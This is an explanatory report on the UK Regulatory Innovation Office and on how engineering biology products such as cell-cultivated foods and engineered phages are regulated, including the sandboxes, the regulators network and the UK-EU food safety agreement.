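# The UK Regulatory Innovation Office and the regulation of engineering biology

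## The office, its powers and the regulators it works with

The Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO) is a unit of the UK government that works with regulators to bring new technologies to market sooner. Ministers launched it in October 2024 with four initial priorities: drones, AI in healthcare, space, and engineering biology. It has about 30 officials and some grant money. It does not license products and cannot order regulators to act.

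### Engineering biology and the bodies that regulate it

Engineering biology is the design and modification of cells, organisms or biological molecules to make useful products. The older term "synthetic biology" covers much the same field. David Willetts, who chairs the office, describes the usual method in *Regulation and innovation* (2026), a paper giving his personal views. Scientists design a section of DNA with a known effect and insert it into an organism, which then makes more of a vitamin, for example, or resists a disease. Modified yeast grown in a tank can make a milk protein that normally comes from cows. Willetts counts the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 as another product of the field. Companies are working on microbes that turn sugar or plant matter into fuel.

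The UK has no single regulator for engineering biology, but four bodies matter most. The UK's approach is to regulate the uses of a technology rather than the technology as a whole. Willetts defended this at the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's hearing *The role of regulators* (2025), saying that a treatment that goes into a human needs different rules from a product that goes on the soil or into a piece of equipment.

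| Body | What it controls | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food Standards Agency (FSA) | Safety assessment of novel foods (broadly, foods that people did not commonly eat before 1997) and of genetically modified food and feed; ministers decide on authorisation | Milk protein from modified yeast |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Medicines, vaccines, medical devices and clinical trials | An mRNA vaccine |
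| Health and Safety Executive (HSE) | Contained use of genetically modified organisms, meaning work behind barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment; also workplace safety and pesticides | The yeast while it is in the tank |
| Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) | Deliberate release of genetically modified organisms in England, meaning their intentional introduction into the environment without such barriers | A field trial of a modified crop |

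(Food Standards Scotland does the FSA's job in Scotland, and the devolved governments decide on releases in their own territories.)

The HSE and Defra rules in the table are exceptions to this doctrine because they depend on how scientists made the organism, whatever its purpose. So the maker of a yeast-derived milk protein already deals with two regulators, the HSE for the yeast in the tank and the FSA for the food.

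A start-up may also not know at first what its organism will be used for. Willetts gives the example of a modification that makes cells glow. A doctor could use it to track cells in a diagnosis, and someone else could sell a pot plant that lights up at night. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement a "regulatory potpourri" at the committee's hearing *The work of Innovate UK and the Regulatory Innovation Office* (2026), and Willetts agreed. A network of the relevant regulators now tries to point companies to the right one.

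Public opinion limits what any of these bodies can do. American shoppers can buy a nutritionally enhanced purple tomato that came out of research in Norwich, but British shoppers cannot because it is genetically modified. Willetts attributes this more to British attitudes than to rules inherited from the EU, and writes that the office is not reopening the wider debate on genetic modification.

### Where the office came from

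In February 2023 Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, wrote to the Chancellor about regulatory obstacles to new technologies. A series of reviews followed, some under his successor, Angela McLean. In its first annual report, *One Year On*, the Regulatory Innovation Office (2025) sorts the problems from that year into four groups.

Regulators lack the staff, money and specialist skills to deal with unfamiliar products. Their remits are fragmented, so innovators do not know where to go. Rules are hard to time because they lag behind technology but can stifle it if they come too early. Regulators are also averse to risk, which Willetts suggests is partly because officials may fear taking the blame if something goes wrong, with no public figure defending them. Fragmentation is an obvious problem in engineering biology, as is short staffing at the FSA, which had to build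 a domestic food regime after Brexit.

In December 2023 the Conservative government published a National Vision for Engineering Biology, promising £2 billion over ten years and making regulation and standards one of its priorities. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour pledged to create a Regulatory Innovation Office out of existing functions across government. The office would help regulators update their rules, speed up approvals and co-ordinate where their remits met. After Labour won, Vallance, who had written the 2023 letter, became science minister and set up the office.

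The launch statement of 8 October 2024, on Parallel Parliament's page *Regulatory Innovation Office* (2024), placed the office inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Department for Business and Trade kept wider oversight of regulators' performance. Much of the office's work predated it, because it took over the functions of the Regulatory Horizons Council, an expert advisory body, and the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, a grant scheme, as Computer Weekly's *David Willetts to chair Regulatory Innovation Office* reported. Willetts, a Conservative peer who was science minister from 2010 to 2014, became chair in March 2025.

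### What the office can do

Its most tangible tool is the money it provides through two funds. The Regulators' Pioneer Fund pays regulators and local authorities to try new approaches, and awarded about £8.9 million in its fourth round in October 2025. The newer AI Capability Fund helps regulators use AI to speed up their own work, and awarded £3.6 million in its first year. In July 2026 Willetts told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the funds had budgets of about £8 million and £4 million for the year. Vallance had also announced £70 million for the office to spend over the spending review period, which Willetts thought would probably go through the same two funds. Spread over the three years for which the 2025 review set day-to-day budgets, the £70 million would average about £23 million a year, roughly double the two funds' current combined budget.

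These sums are small even by the standards of a single regulator, but they can pay for staff and change what a regulator works on. At the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's hearing *Regulators and growth* (2026), Willetts said the FSA would itself say that its sandbox, a supervised programme for companies with cell-cultivated products, was happening only because the office had helped to pay for it. He added that the FSA had told him that outside money tied to a government priority left it less open to legal challenge from other food companies that wanted their own products to come first.

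The office also tries to influence ministerial steer letters, in which the minister responsible for a regulator sets out what the government wants from it. The office does not send these letters on its own authority and has to persuade the sponsoring department to include what it wants. It has had the most practice at this in aviation. In April 2025 Vallance and the aviation minister, Mike Kane, wrote to the Civil Aviation Authority about priorities for drones, and Willetts told MPs that a later letter from the transport department was stronger still. He considers steer letters powerful and underused, and said that too many of them are long lists of nice things with no order of priority.

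Baroness Hayter, who chaired the Lords hearing, asked whether such letters might undermine regulators' independence. Willetts answered that regulators remain bound by the law and still make the specific decisions, while ministers can reasonably ask them to consider wider benefits. This division of roles will matter more if Parliament passes the Regulating for Growth Bill. The UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026) sets out plans to give steers a statutory basis and to require regulators to report on how they support growth.

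Much of the office's daily work consists of meetings where officials go through the wording of the rules with start-ups and regulators. Willetts recalled questions like "What exactly does this sentence in Schedule 7 mean?" from one of them. His favourite case is a company that had permission from the Civil Aviation Authority to fly drones over fields, but believed it needed separate clearance from the HSE to drop slug pellets from them. The wait would have made it miss the autumn planting season and lose a year's revenue. The office asked the HSE, which confirmed that the company needed no further assessment. When two regulators do both need to assess a product, the office presses them to do so at the same time. In its first annual report, the office said it had dealt with more than 150 businesses and more than 40 regulators.

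The office relies on the Regulatory Horizons Council for longer-range advice. Willetts calls the council, which dates from 2020, the think tank to his operational team. Its best-known success is a 2021 report in which it argued that nuclear fusion is inherently safer than fission and needs a different regulatory regime. Ministers accepted the advice, and the UK does not apply its fission rules to fusion. The council has also reported on engineering biology. Its reports are not binding, so they take effect only if ministers and regulators act on them.

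### The argument over its powers

The Regulatory Innovation Office has no statutory powers and is not legally separate from its department, though Willetts told the Business and Trade Committee in 2025 that it could "cajole". The office says on its web page that it updates regulation, speeds up approval times and ensures that regulators work together effectively. It cannot do any of these things by itself, because ministers and Parliament change the rules and regulators run the approvals.

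Onwurah, who had worked on the plans for the office in opposition, asked in July 2026 how it could tell the FSA or any other regulator what to do with very little money and no remit across government. Willetts replied that it was not a super-regulator and worked through persuasion with strong ministerial backing, which he called "a sharpened carrot". Onwurah was not fully satisfied. She said that influence across government is hard to exert and that the committee needed measures of how well he was exerting it. She also asked who would write broad principles for technologies that no regulator yet covers. Willetts said that individual regulators had the lead, and that the office would point out any gap it found.

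Willetts argues against a stronger body, an extra regulator with power to override the existing ones, which he calls the "n+1" option. He says it could add another stage to a process that is already too slow, would need legislation to move legal responsibilities, and would make the existing regulators look like subordinates. His more fundamental objection is that how much risk citizens should bear is a political decision, which elected ministers should make and answer for.

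In the same paper, Willetts concedes that the present model is "dysfunctional", because regulators have no obligation to take a wide view of risks and benefits and there is no real mechanism for overriding them when they do not. He proposes a group of ministers, including the Treasury, who could send a letter of instruction to one or more regulators. The office would bring them the cases it had failed to settle. Willetts and the advocates of a super-regulator therefore agree that somebody should be able to overrule a regulator's narrow view, but disagree about whether that should be an official body or a group of politicians.

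In October 2026, *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) proposed something between the two, a statutory UK Innovation Office with stronger powers across all sectors. John Kingman is a former senior Treasury official and Shriti Vadera a former minister. Their office would oversee trials under modified rules and, where the trials succeed, see through changes to the regulations. This is much narrower than a general power to overrule regulators, and Willetts already wants part of it. He has argued for wider use of the kind of power the Financial Conduct Authority has to suspend some rules inside a sandbox. The planned Bill would extend such powers, though he expects them to go to the regulators and not to his office.

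How much the office's lack of formal power matters depends on why regulators are slow. Willetts says they very rarely tell him an idea is bad, and far more often say they would love to help but are too busy. If lack of time is the usual obstacle, a grant and some ministerial pressure may well be enough, and the FSA's willingness to run a sandbox is consistent with this. Persuasion will help much less where an Act of Parliament is the obstacle, or where a regulator has looked at a product and disagrees. The evidence on which of these obstacles is more common comes mostly from Willetts.

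The office works by persuasion and so depends heavily on Willetts, which makes his outside interests relevant. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he co-chairs an engineering biology investment fund and is "now not allowed, quite rightly," to take part in the fund's decisions. At the same hearing, he answered for the office's work on engineering biology. By contrast, he has withdrawn from the office's work on space regulation since becoming chair of SaxaVord, a launch site in Shetland.

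### After the abolition of DSIT

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, the department that housed the office. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet, the Department for Business and Trade took on science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Telecoms and online safety went to the culture department, and AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office.

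The Regulatory Innovation Office does not appear in the fact sheet. BIST is the most likely department for it, since BIST now combines innovation policy with the old business department's lead on regulation. If so, the split of October 2024 has ended, and the office is in the same department as the officials who oversee regulators' performance and manage policy on steer letters. Its day-to-day minister before the change was Baroness Lloyd. In September 2026, MLex's *UK watchdogs to see 'practical changes' to push growth, finance minister says* (2026) named Jonathan Reynolds as business minister, so he would head the office's department if it moved to BIST. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the government has confirmed which department the office is in or named its minister.

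The office's priorities are also unsettled. Early in 2026 ministers added robotics and the use of technology in defence to the original four. In July Willetts expected them to choose further areas in the autumn, but neither a new list nor a second annual report appears to have been published, although the first report came out on 21 October 2025. Engineering biology was already getting a little less attention. Willetts told MPs that the office did a lot of work on the first four priorities in its first year and now keeps "a watching brief" on them. The number of officials grew only from about 25 in February 2026 to just over 30 in July, with two more subjects to cover.

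At the October 2026 Budget the Chancellor, John Healey, restored the Better Regulation Executive, which Kingman and Vadera had also recommended. The executive is better placed in government than the office. It is a joint unit of the Treasury and the Office of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026), and its chair, William Sargent, has already attended Cabinet. The ministers who oversee it include the Secretary of State for BIST. Its main target is to cut the administrative cost of regulation to business by 25%, or £5.6 billion a year, before the end of the Parliament. This differs from getting a new food or medicine through its first approval, but the two bodies will seek attention from many of the same regulators.

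## Speeding up approval of new foods with a sandbox

Food was the main subject of the office's engineering biology work in its first year. The office had identified companies whose products were already on sale in other countries but, until recently, had no clear route to British shops. Some make cell-cultivated products, which are foods made from animal or plant cells grown outside the organism, such as beef grown in a tank. Others use precision fermentation, in which microbes such as yeast make a specific ingredient, such as milk protein. To help these companies, the office has backed the FSA's regulatory sandbox, in which the regulator and companies work through real cases of new products.

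### The Engineering Biology Sandbox Fund

The FSA's first grant for the sandbox came from the Engineering Biology Sandbox Fund, which DSIT opened in February 2024, eight months before ministers launched the office. Only regulators can apply, and one must lead each bid and be accountable for the money. Companies, universities and other regulators can join as partners. Nobody can spend the money on commercial activity.

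DSIT's *Engineering Biology Sandbox Fund Competition Brief* (2024) sets out how assessors mark each bid out of 100. They give up to 30 marks for the problem and the evidence that somebody wants it solved, and up to 30 for what the grant would add to the regulator's normal work. Governance and delivery carry 20 marks, the team 10 and value for money 10. The regulator has to explain why it cannot itself pay for the sandbox and what would happen without the grant. A bid needs 60 marks to pass, and DSIT then funds the passing bids from the highest score down until the money runs out. Each bid is capped at £1.6 million.

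DSIT set aside £5 million, including £200,000 for running costs. The government's list of winners, *Engineering Biology Sandbox Fund* (2025), shows two awards.

| Round | Bids closed | Most DSIT expected to award | Awarded | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | April 2024 | £1.8 million | £1.6 million | FSA, for cell-cultivated products |
| 2 | July 2025 | £3 million | £921,246 | MHRA, for engineered phages (viruses that infect bacteria) |

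Regulators won about £2.5 million of the £4.8 million on offer, and DSIT funded two projects instead of the three to five it had planned. Nearly all the shortfall was in the second round. The £2.1 million left over from that round was more than the largest grant a regulator could request, so if DSIT followed its own rules, either nobody else bid or no other bid reached 60 marks. A regulator that is too busy to think about new technology may also be too busy to write a bid, which is a weakness in a fund that relies on regulators to apply. DSIT had left open the possibility of a small third round, but it is now too late for one because the fund's terms require a project to run for at least six months and finish by 31 March 2027.

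### Whether the sandbox suspends any rules

In July 2026 Onwurah asked Willetts what a sandbox was, using the FSA's as an example. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that in a sandbox "you suspend some regulations" while companies work with the regulator on case studies. But the office says in its first annual report, *One Year On*, that its work with the FSA leaves the UK's strict food safety requirements unchanged.

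Willetts was describing sandboxes in general, so there is no conflict. He added that regulators suspend rules only where possible, and that there are significant constraints on which ones they can suspend. Under DSIT's looser definition, every sandbox involves extensive dialogue between the industry and the regulator, and regulators often relax rules but do not have to.

The FSA's sandbox fits the looser definition. Companies in it need the same authorisation as those outside, and cannot sell their products any earlier. In practice the sandbox is a research programme with an advice service. Any time it saves has to come from better applications or quicker assessment, because the tests are no easier to pass.

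### From application to decision

The FSA chose eight companies for the sandbox and named them in March 2025. Hoxton Farms, Roslin Technologies and Uncommon Bio are British, Gourmey and Vital Meat are French, Mosa Meat is Dutch, BlueNalu is American and Vow is Australian.

Suppose that a company wants to sell pork fat grown from pig cells. This is a novel food, so the company needs authorisation before it can put the fat on the market in Great Britain. (EU food law applies in Northern Ireland.)

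The company has to provide evidence of where the cells came from, what it feeds them, what is in the finished fat, and whether the fat could be contaminated or cause allergic reactions. The *Engineering Biology Sandbox Fund* list puts the cost of applying at £350,000 to £500,000 per product. With no earlier British case to follow, a company can easily run the wrong tests and have to start again.

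The sandbox probably helps most at this stage. The FSA collects evidence from the companies about their cells and production methods, works out what it needs to know about safety, and publishes the answers as guidance that companies outside the sandbox can also use. Early topics included how to test for allergens and assess nutritional value. In July 2026 the FSA and Food Standards Scotland published four more guidance documents (FoodBev Media, *FSA publishes new guidance for cell-cultivated food businesses*, 2026). The FSA also set up a Business Support Service to offer one-to-one talks to companies making cell-cultivated or precision-fermented foods, whether or not they are in the sandbox.

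Taste trials also happen at this stage. A food company needs to know whether people like its product, and investors want to know too. But companies cannot legally put an unauthorised novel food on the market, and they were unsure how to hold a tasting legally. In October 2025 the office promised that companies would know the steps for holding one by that December.

The company sends its application to the FSA and Food Standards Scotland, whose officials check that it is complete. Talks beforehand should help more applications pass this check.

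**Safety assessment.** FSA scientists, advised by an independent committee, then assess whether the fat is safe, and whether it would mislead consumers or leave them worse nourished than the food it replaces. The law allows nine months for this, but time spent waiting for missing data doesn't count, so an incomplete application can take far longer. The sandbox gives the assessors a head start because they have already studied how companies make these products. They can also keep talking to the company after it has applied, and consult a network of foreign regulators that the FSA has set up with the office's support.

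The FSA and Food Standards Scotland consult the public and advise ministers on whether to authorise the fat and on what terms, including its name on the label. Ministers in England, Scotland and Wales then decide. The FSA can use the sandbox to settle labelling questions in advance, but it cannot make ministers decide faster, and cultivated meat may well be controversial enough to make them hesitate.

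### What the office has reported

Most of the published results come from *One Year On* and date from October 2025. The office said it had given the FSA £3 million. This included the £1.6 million from the sandbox fund, which the FSA had applied for before the office existed. In the previous six months, seven precision fermentation companies had moved to the next stage of authorisation. Applications for cell-cultivated products had nearly doubled, and three companies that had not planned to apply in the UK had done so. The FSA would complete its first two risk assessments of cell-cultivated products by February 2027, and the first products could be on the market within three years.

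These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. The office did not give the number of applications before or after the near doubling, and an increase from four to seven would fit the description. Willetts told MPs in July 2026 that there had been a "near doubling" of businesses applying, but he seems to have been repeating the figure from nine months earlier. The seven fermentation companies moved forward one stage but were still some way from approval. The office also pointed to Clean Food Group, a precision fermentation company that bought a factory in Liverpool in September 2025, as a sign of confidence in the approval route. That may be right, but the company may have had other reasons for the purchase.

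On 1 December 2026, the FSA and Food Standards Scotland announced that they would extend the sandbox by a year, to March 2028, and add precision-fermented foods, according to EconoTimes' *UK Extends Cell-Cultivated Products Sandbox to March 2028, Adds Precision-Fermented Foods* (2026). The extra money comes from BIST, as Grylls (2026) reported in *UK extends novel foods sandbox with new funding*. This suggests that the new department has confidence in the programme, but it fits a little awkwardly with the sandbox fund's original terms, under which DSIT would not support projects that needed continuing government money to deliver their benefits.

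As of early December 2026, there is no sign that ministers have authorised a cell-cultivated product for people to eat. In November, though, Ivy Farm Technologies, a British company outside the original eight, won approval to supply its cultivated Wagyu beef for pet food, as West (2026) reported in *UK start-up secures approval to supply lab-grown Wagyu to pet food market*. Pet food does not go through novel food authorisation, so this approval is not evidence that the sandbox works. The sandbox's first real test is the February 2027 deadline for the two risk assessments.

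### Testing the 50% figure

The office's most prominent claim about food is that the projects it funds will halve approval times. *One Year On* said the projects "are expected to" cut approval times by 50% for cell-cultivated and precision-fermented foods. It put this forecast under the less cautious words "2x faster approvals for innovators" and went on to say that businesses were already seeing the benefits of faster approval. Nine months later Willetts told MPs that the office and the FSA were "aiming to halve" the time. The 50% cut was first a forecast and later a target, and nobody has yet reported that it has been achieved.

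It also has no published baseline. The office has not said how many months the process took before, or whether it is counting to the end of the safety assessment or to the ministers' decision. No cell-cultivated product had been through the whole process in Britain, so any comparison would have to use other novel foods, which may be much easier to assess.

Extra staff could explain a large part of any improvement. An application might take 24 months, 14 of them spent waiting for a reviewer. If the FSA hired enough people to cut that wait to two months, the total would fall to 12, even if the FSA had learned nothing from the sandbox. The office itself attributes the progress of the seven fermentation companies to "dedicated resource" for the most innovative foods.

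How long any reduction in approval times lasts will depend on its cause. Guidance and expertise should keep saving time after March 2028, but a gain from additional assessors will disappear if their funding ends. If the FSA moved assessors from other novel foods, delays to those foods would offset part of the gain.

The data needed to settle this may already exist. The office and the FSA have agreed on performance indicators that include how long companies take to pass through each stage, how many pass, and feedback from businesses. But when Onwurah asked Willetts in July 2026 which metrics he used, he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the office had published none of its own, and referred her to the government's measures for the whole regulatory system. She replied that this made the office's performance hard to judge. Willetts said the office did track progress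 with individual regulators, and offered to send examples of its benchmarks.

The office has shown elsewhere that more openness is possible. In *One Year On*, the Civil Aviation Authority commits to publishing average licensing times for space operators and average approval times for complex drone flights, but there is no such commitment for the FSA. The sandbox fund requires each regulator to publish a report on its project and the lessons learned, so the FSA should eventually have to publish at least some evidence.

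### The Regulating for Growth Bill

Although the FSA's sandbox works within existing rules, the government wants regulators to be able to go further. In the King's Speech of May 2026, it announced the Regulating for Growth Bill, which is not yet law. Willetts told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the Bill would give regulators greater power to suspend rules temporarily, so that sandboxes could try out a wider range of technologies.

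The effect on food would depend on which rules the FSA could suspend. If it could lift the ban on selling unauthorised novel foods, a company might serve its pork fat in a few restaurants for six months and learn a lot about demand. But diners would eat the fat before the safety assessment was complete, and the office could no longer say that its food work does not change safety requirements. Suspending a procedural rule, such as a fixed order of steps, would carry much less risk but also achieve less.

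The safeguards are therefore the most important part of the proposal. Willetts mentioned one to MPs, which was that suspensions would be temporary. A sensible regime for food would also need to limit the number of participants, require their informed consent, provide a way to stop a trial quickly and list the safety rules that no regulator could suspend.

At the same hearing, right after Willetts had described the new power, Onwurah raised a safety concern. She had been worried to learn that researchers were looking at using the bacterium E. coli to deliver treatments, which she called great science with obvious regulatory concerns. Willetts replied that the present sandbox covers only novel foods. His answer is fair for the FSA's programme, but it does not address the new power, which any regulator might use for any technology.

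Another objection is constitutional: Parliament made these rules, and a regulator that can suspend them is deciding how much risk the public should bear. Willetts argues that elected ministers should make such decisions, so by his reasoning a minister should probably have to approve any suspension that affects safety.

### The agreement with the EU

Separate British approvals are useful only while Britain has separate rules. On 20 November 2026 the UK and the EU announced a sanitary and phytosanitary (SPS) agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health. The draft text, the European Commission's *Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026), would apply EU rules in the UK on food safety, labelling, genetically modified organisms and much else, except in "areas specifically excepted". The UK would have to update its rules when the EU changed its own.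 It could comment on new EU rules at an early stage but would have no vote on them.

The negotiators agreed on an exception to this, under which the UK will keep responsibility for assessing the safety of cultivated meat and of foods made with advanced fermentation, as Astley (2026) reported in *EU-UK reset agreement grants exemption for cultivated meat and precision fermentation* for GFI Europe, a non-profit that promotes these foods. Without it, a cultivated food would have needed approval under EU rules to be sold in Britain, which would have undercut the FSA's sandbox. Other novel foods, such as a new plant extract, would presumably follow the EU's system.

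The exemption protects the British route to market but does not enlarge the market. The maker of the pork fat could sell it in Britain with a British authorisation but would need a separate one for the EU. In November 2026 the FSA and Food Standards Scotland published guidance on exporting cell-cultivated products to countries outside the EU only, according to FoodBev Media's *Food Standards Agency and Food Standards Scotland publish cell-based food export guidance* (2026). A quick British approval may still help a small company make a first sale and give it evidence to show investors.

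None of this is in force. The planned start date is 1 March 2028, according to *Concerns raised over food safety in new UK-EU pact* (Grylls, 2026). The sandbox's funding is due to end the same month. *UK–EU SPS and ETS agreements* (Fella, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, explains that lawyers first have to check the draft, translators have to put it into the EU's languages, and both sides have to sign and ratify it. The agreement cannot enter into force until they have also ratified two others, on emissions trading and on a youth exchange scheme, although they could agree to apply it provisionally. The government introduced the European Partnership Bill on 26 November to make the necessary changes to domestic law. A side that ended the agreement in its first ten years would normally have to pay the other's costs of rebuilding border checks.

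England has its own, lighter rules for precision-bred crops, whose genetic changes could also have come from traditional breeding, but it can keep them only temporarily. In June 2026, *High Court ruling on gene editing puts SPS deal at risk* (Clarke, 2026) reported that a court defeat could weaken the government's negotiating position in seeking an exception for gene-edited crops. The negotiators later agreed that England could keep its framework until July 2028, when new EU rules for such plants take effect, and that businesses could keep marketing products under it until October 2029. Denis Murphy, a biotechnologist at the University of South Wales, gave these dates in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK-EU Sanitary and Phytosanitary (SPS) agreement* (2026).

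Gideon Henderson, a former chief scientific adviser at the environment department, called the arrangement good news because a halt until 2028 might have driven companies overseas. Katrina Hayter, who runs the crop research institute Niab, also welcomed the period of continuity but warned that differences between the English and EU frameworks raise questions about field trials, approvals and commercial development. New crop varieties usually take years to develop, so a breeder who starts work in England now will probably have to sell the result under the EU's rules.

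## Products that need several regulators

The FSA's sandbox deals with products that are plainly food. Other engineering biology products have several possible uses and may need approval from three or four bodies before anyone can sell them. The government has responded mainly by bringing the regulators together in a network. It is also paying some of the regulators to work out a joint approach to engineered phages, one difficult class of products.

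### The Engineering Biology Regulators Network

The network dates from 2023. DSIT convened it until July 2026, and BIST has presumably taken over. The members share information and good practice, identify common problems and work on solutions, but each still makes its own decisions. DSIT's *Engineering Biology Regulators Network*, a web page, lists 12 members. Besides the FSA, MHRA, HSE and Defra, they are:

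- the Veterinary Medicines Directorate (VMD)
- the Animal and Plant Health Agency
- the Environment Agency
- the Office for Product Safety and Standards
- the Human Tissue Authority
- the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority
- the Information Commissioner's Office
- the Civil Aviation Authority

Until 2025, outsiders could not easily find out who belonged to the network. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's engineering biology report, *Don't fail to scale* (2025), drew attention to this. When peers debated the report, Willetts spoke of the network's "obscurity and secrecy", according to Parallel Parliament's *Engineering Biology (Science and Technology Committee Report) Debate* (2025). He recalled that even Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had said she did not know who the members were. By April 2025 the government had published their names,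 with a contact address for each.

In July 2026 Willetts told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the regulators now met in a single co-ordination group with a "no wrong door" approach, following the Lords committee's recommendation. He did not name the group but appears to have meant this network. If a company writes to the MHRA about a problem that is the HSE's responsibility, the MHRA should direct the company to the HSE. If several regulators have an interest in the product, they should meet and then advise the company where to go.

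There is very little evidence of how well this works. Willetts's example was the slug-pellet drone company, which had nothing to do with engineering biology. Nobody appears to have published how many companies the network has redirected, how long it took, or whether they got a useful answer. Redirection also solves only the simplest problem, a company talking to the wrong regulator, and doesn't reduce the number of approvals a company needs.

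### An engineered phage for patients, chickens and meat

Phages are attractive because they can kill antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and each kind attacks only a narrow range of bacteria. A British company that engineers a phage to kill *Salmonella* might want to treat patients with it, give it to chickens, and spray it on raw chicken meat.

Duignan, Adriaenssens and colleagues (2026), in *Phages for One Health*, describe most of the route the company would have to follow.

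| Stage or use | Who decides | What the company needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory work and production | HSE | Compliance with the rules on contained use |
| Clinical trial | MHRA and a research ethics committee; also HSE or Defra | Approval of the trial, and a ruling on whether it is contained use or deliberate release |
| Sale as a human medicine | MHRA, after Defra, HSE or both | A marketing authorisation |
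| Routine use in the NHS | Separate bodies for England, Scotland and Wales | Evidence that the benefits justify the cost |
| Treatment for chickens | VMD, and Defra for the environment | A veterinary marketing authorisation |
| Additive in chicken feed | FSA, and Defra for the environment | Authorisation as a feed additive |
| Spray for raw meat | FSA | Unclear, because there may be no set procedure |

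If the phage is for treating patients, the MHRA's requirements depend on what the company changed. If it only removed a gene for a toxin, the phage is an ordinary biological medicine. If it added a gene that helps to kill *Salmonella*, the phage is a gene therapy and has to meet further legal requirements (Coxon, Bell and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretation guidance for MHRA regulatory considerations for phage therapeutic products*). The EU makes the same distinction, but American regulators do not count the second phage as a gene therapy, because the added gene acts on the bacteria and not on the patient. Both phages are genetically modified organisms, and the MHRA cannot authorise either until Defra or the HSE has signed off an environmental assessment.

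The UK had no licensed phage medicines in June 2025, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *MHRA issues first UK guidance on phage therapies*. Doctors can use phages only as unlicensed medicines, for patients who have no standard antibiotics left to try (University of Southampton's *What is Phage Therapy?*). Anyone making an unlicensed phage in the UK must follow good manufacturing practice, a demanding standard for medicines. Duignan and colleagues report that no UK plant is equipped to make phages for patients to that standard. Yet doctors can import a phage made outside the standard if the MHRA and the NHS judge its quality to be equivalent.

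The same phage given to chickens could be a veterinary medicine or a feed additive. The classification depends on what the product does to the animal and how the company presents it. In *Challenges in regulation of novel Veterinary Medicinal Products*, a presentation from the Veterinary Medicines Directorate, Eckford (2025) gives the example of a probiotic in calf feed, which is a medicine if the maker says it helps to prevent diarrhoea but not if it is sold without a medicinal claim. She describes many phages as "borderline products". A company might therefore have to decide what to put on the label before it knows which regulator to apply to.

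The company may also have to present the same evidence three times unless the regulators agree to accept a common assessment. An application to the VMD includes an environmental risk assessment, and Defra separately considers the effects of releasing a modified organism. Both would want to know how long the phage survives in chicken litter, and this evidence would also be relevant to the human medicine.

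**Meat.** In 2023 the UK had no standard way to authorise phages for use in food, according to Food Safety News' *English phage project gets funding boost* (2023). It was also unclear whether EU law would treat them as additives, processing aids or decontaminants. Campden BRI, a food research company, wrote in a 2016 review for the FSA that a phage is a processing aid if it acts only when the factory applies it, and an additive if it stays active while the meat is on the shelf. The FSA said in 2023 that it was considering whether to bring processing aids into its approval system. By contrast, the US food regulator approved a mixture of phages against *Listeria* on ready-to-eat meat and poultry in 2006. The planned SPS agreement would bring the UK under EU food rules, but that will not help much if the EU has no clear category for phages either.

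These difficulties have affected a liquid phage product that Anisha Thanki, a researcher at the University of Leicester, developed to prevent *Salmonella* in chickens. In 2023 she said that her team had an effective product but "no known way to bring it into wider commercial use". She and her colleagues won an £800,000 research grant partly to find one.

Duignan and colleagues view the rules more favourably. They argue that phages already have a clear framework as human and animal medicines, and that developers are confused because the guidance is hard to find or understand. Some of the authors work for the MHRA and the UK Health Security Agency, so this is partly a regulators' view. Their argument is convincing for a natural phage given to a patient, but less so for one given to chickens, where the company may not know which framework applies. Better guidance also cannot make up for the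 lack of a procedure for meat.

### The MHRA's phage sandbox

The MHRA's £921,246 phage sandbox, which DSIT announced in November 2025, also involves the FSA, the VMD, Defra and the UK Health Security Agency. Scientists at the Quadram Institute, a food and health research centre in Norwich, support them. According to the MHRA, the grant pays for four posts over two years across the five public bodies. These are presumably financial years, given the fund's March 2027 deadline.

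The partners plan to define how regulators should assess and approve these products. According to the *Engineering Biology Sandbox Fund* list, they will produce guidance, toolkits for developers and reference materials, which are well-understood samples that laboratories use to check their tests. Reference materials would help because tests of how well a phage kills bacteria can give different results in different laboratories. Unlike the FSA, the MHRA has named no companies for its sandbox and has promised only an open dialogue with developers.

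As of early December 2026, less than four months before the deadline, the MHRA lists no outputs from the sandbox on its project page. It has published useful guidance on phages, but that came from earlier work. In January 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the MHRA to explain how it would regulate phages, including engineered ones. The government promised guidance on the evidence developers would need in its *Government's response to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's report* (2024). The MHRA published that guidance in June 2025 as *Regulatory considerations for therapeutic use of bacteriophages in the UK*, and the paper by Coxon and colleagues followed in November as a plain-language companion.

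Progress on animals has been slower. The government said in the same 2024 response that the VMD was considering its own guidance on phages. According to Duignan and colleagues, the VMD was still considering this in April 2026. MPs had also asked for an annual report on phage work across human, animal and environmental health. The government refused, saying it was reluctant to favour one technology.

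The list of partners does not include the HSE, which is surprising because the HSE shares responsibility for modified organisms with Defra and is the first regulator the company in the example would deal with. If the partners do not consult it, their guidance could leave out part of the regulatory route.

### Contained use and deliberate release

Barriers determine whether the use of an organism counts as contained use, which the HSE oversees, or deliberate release, which falls to Defra. These barriers can be chemical, physical, like a sealed tank, or biological, such as a genetic change that stops the organism from surviving outside its host. The Regulatory Horizons Council's *Report on the Governance of Engineering Biology* (2025) says that most industrial production needs only the lowest official containment level, and that companies do not find this onerous.

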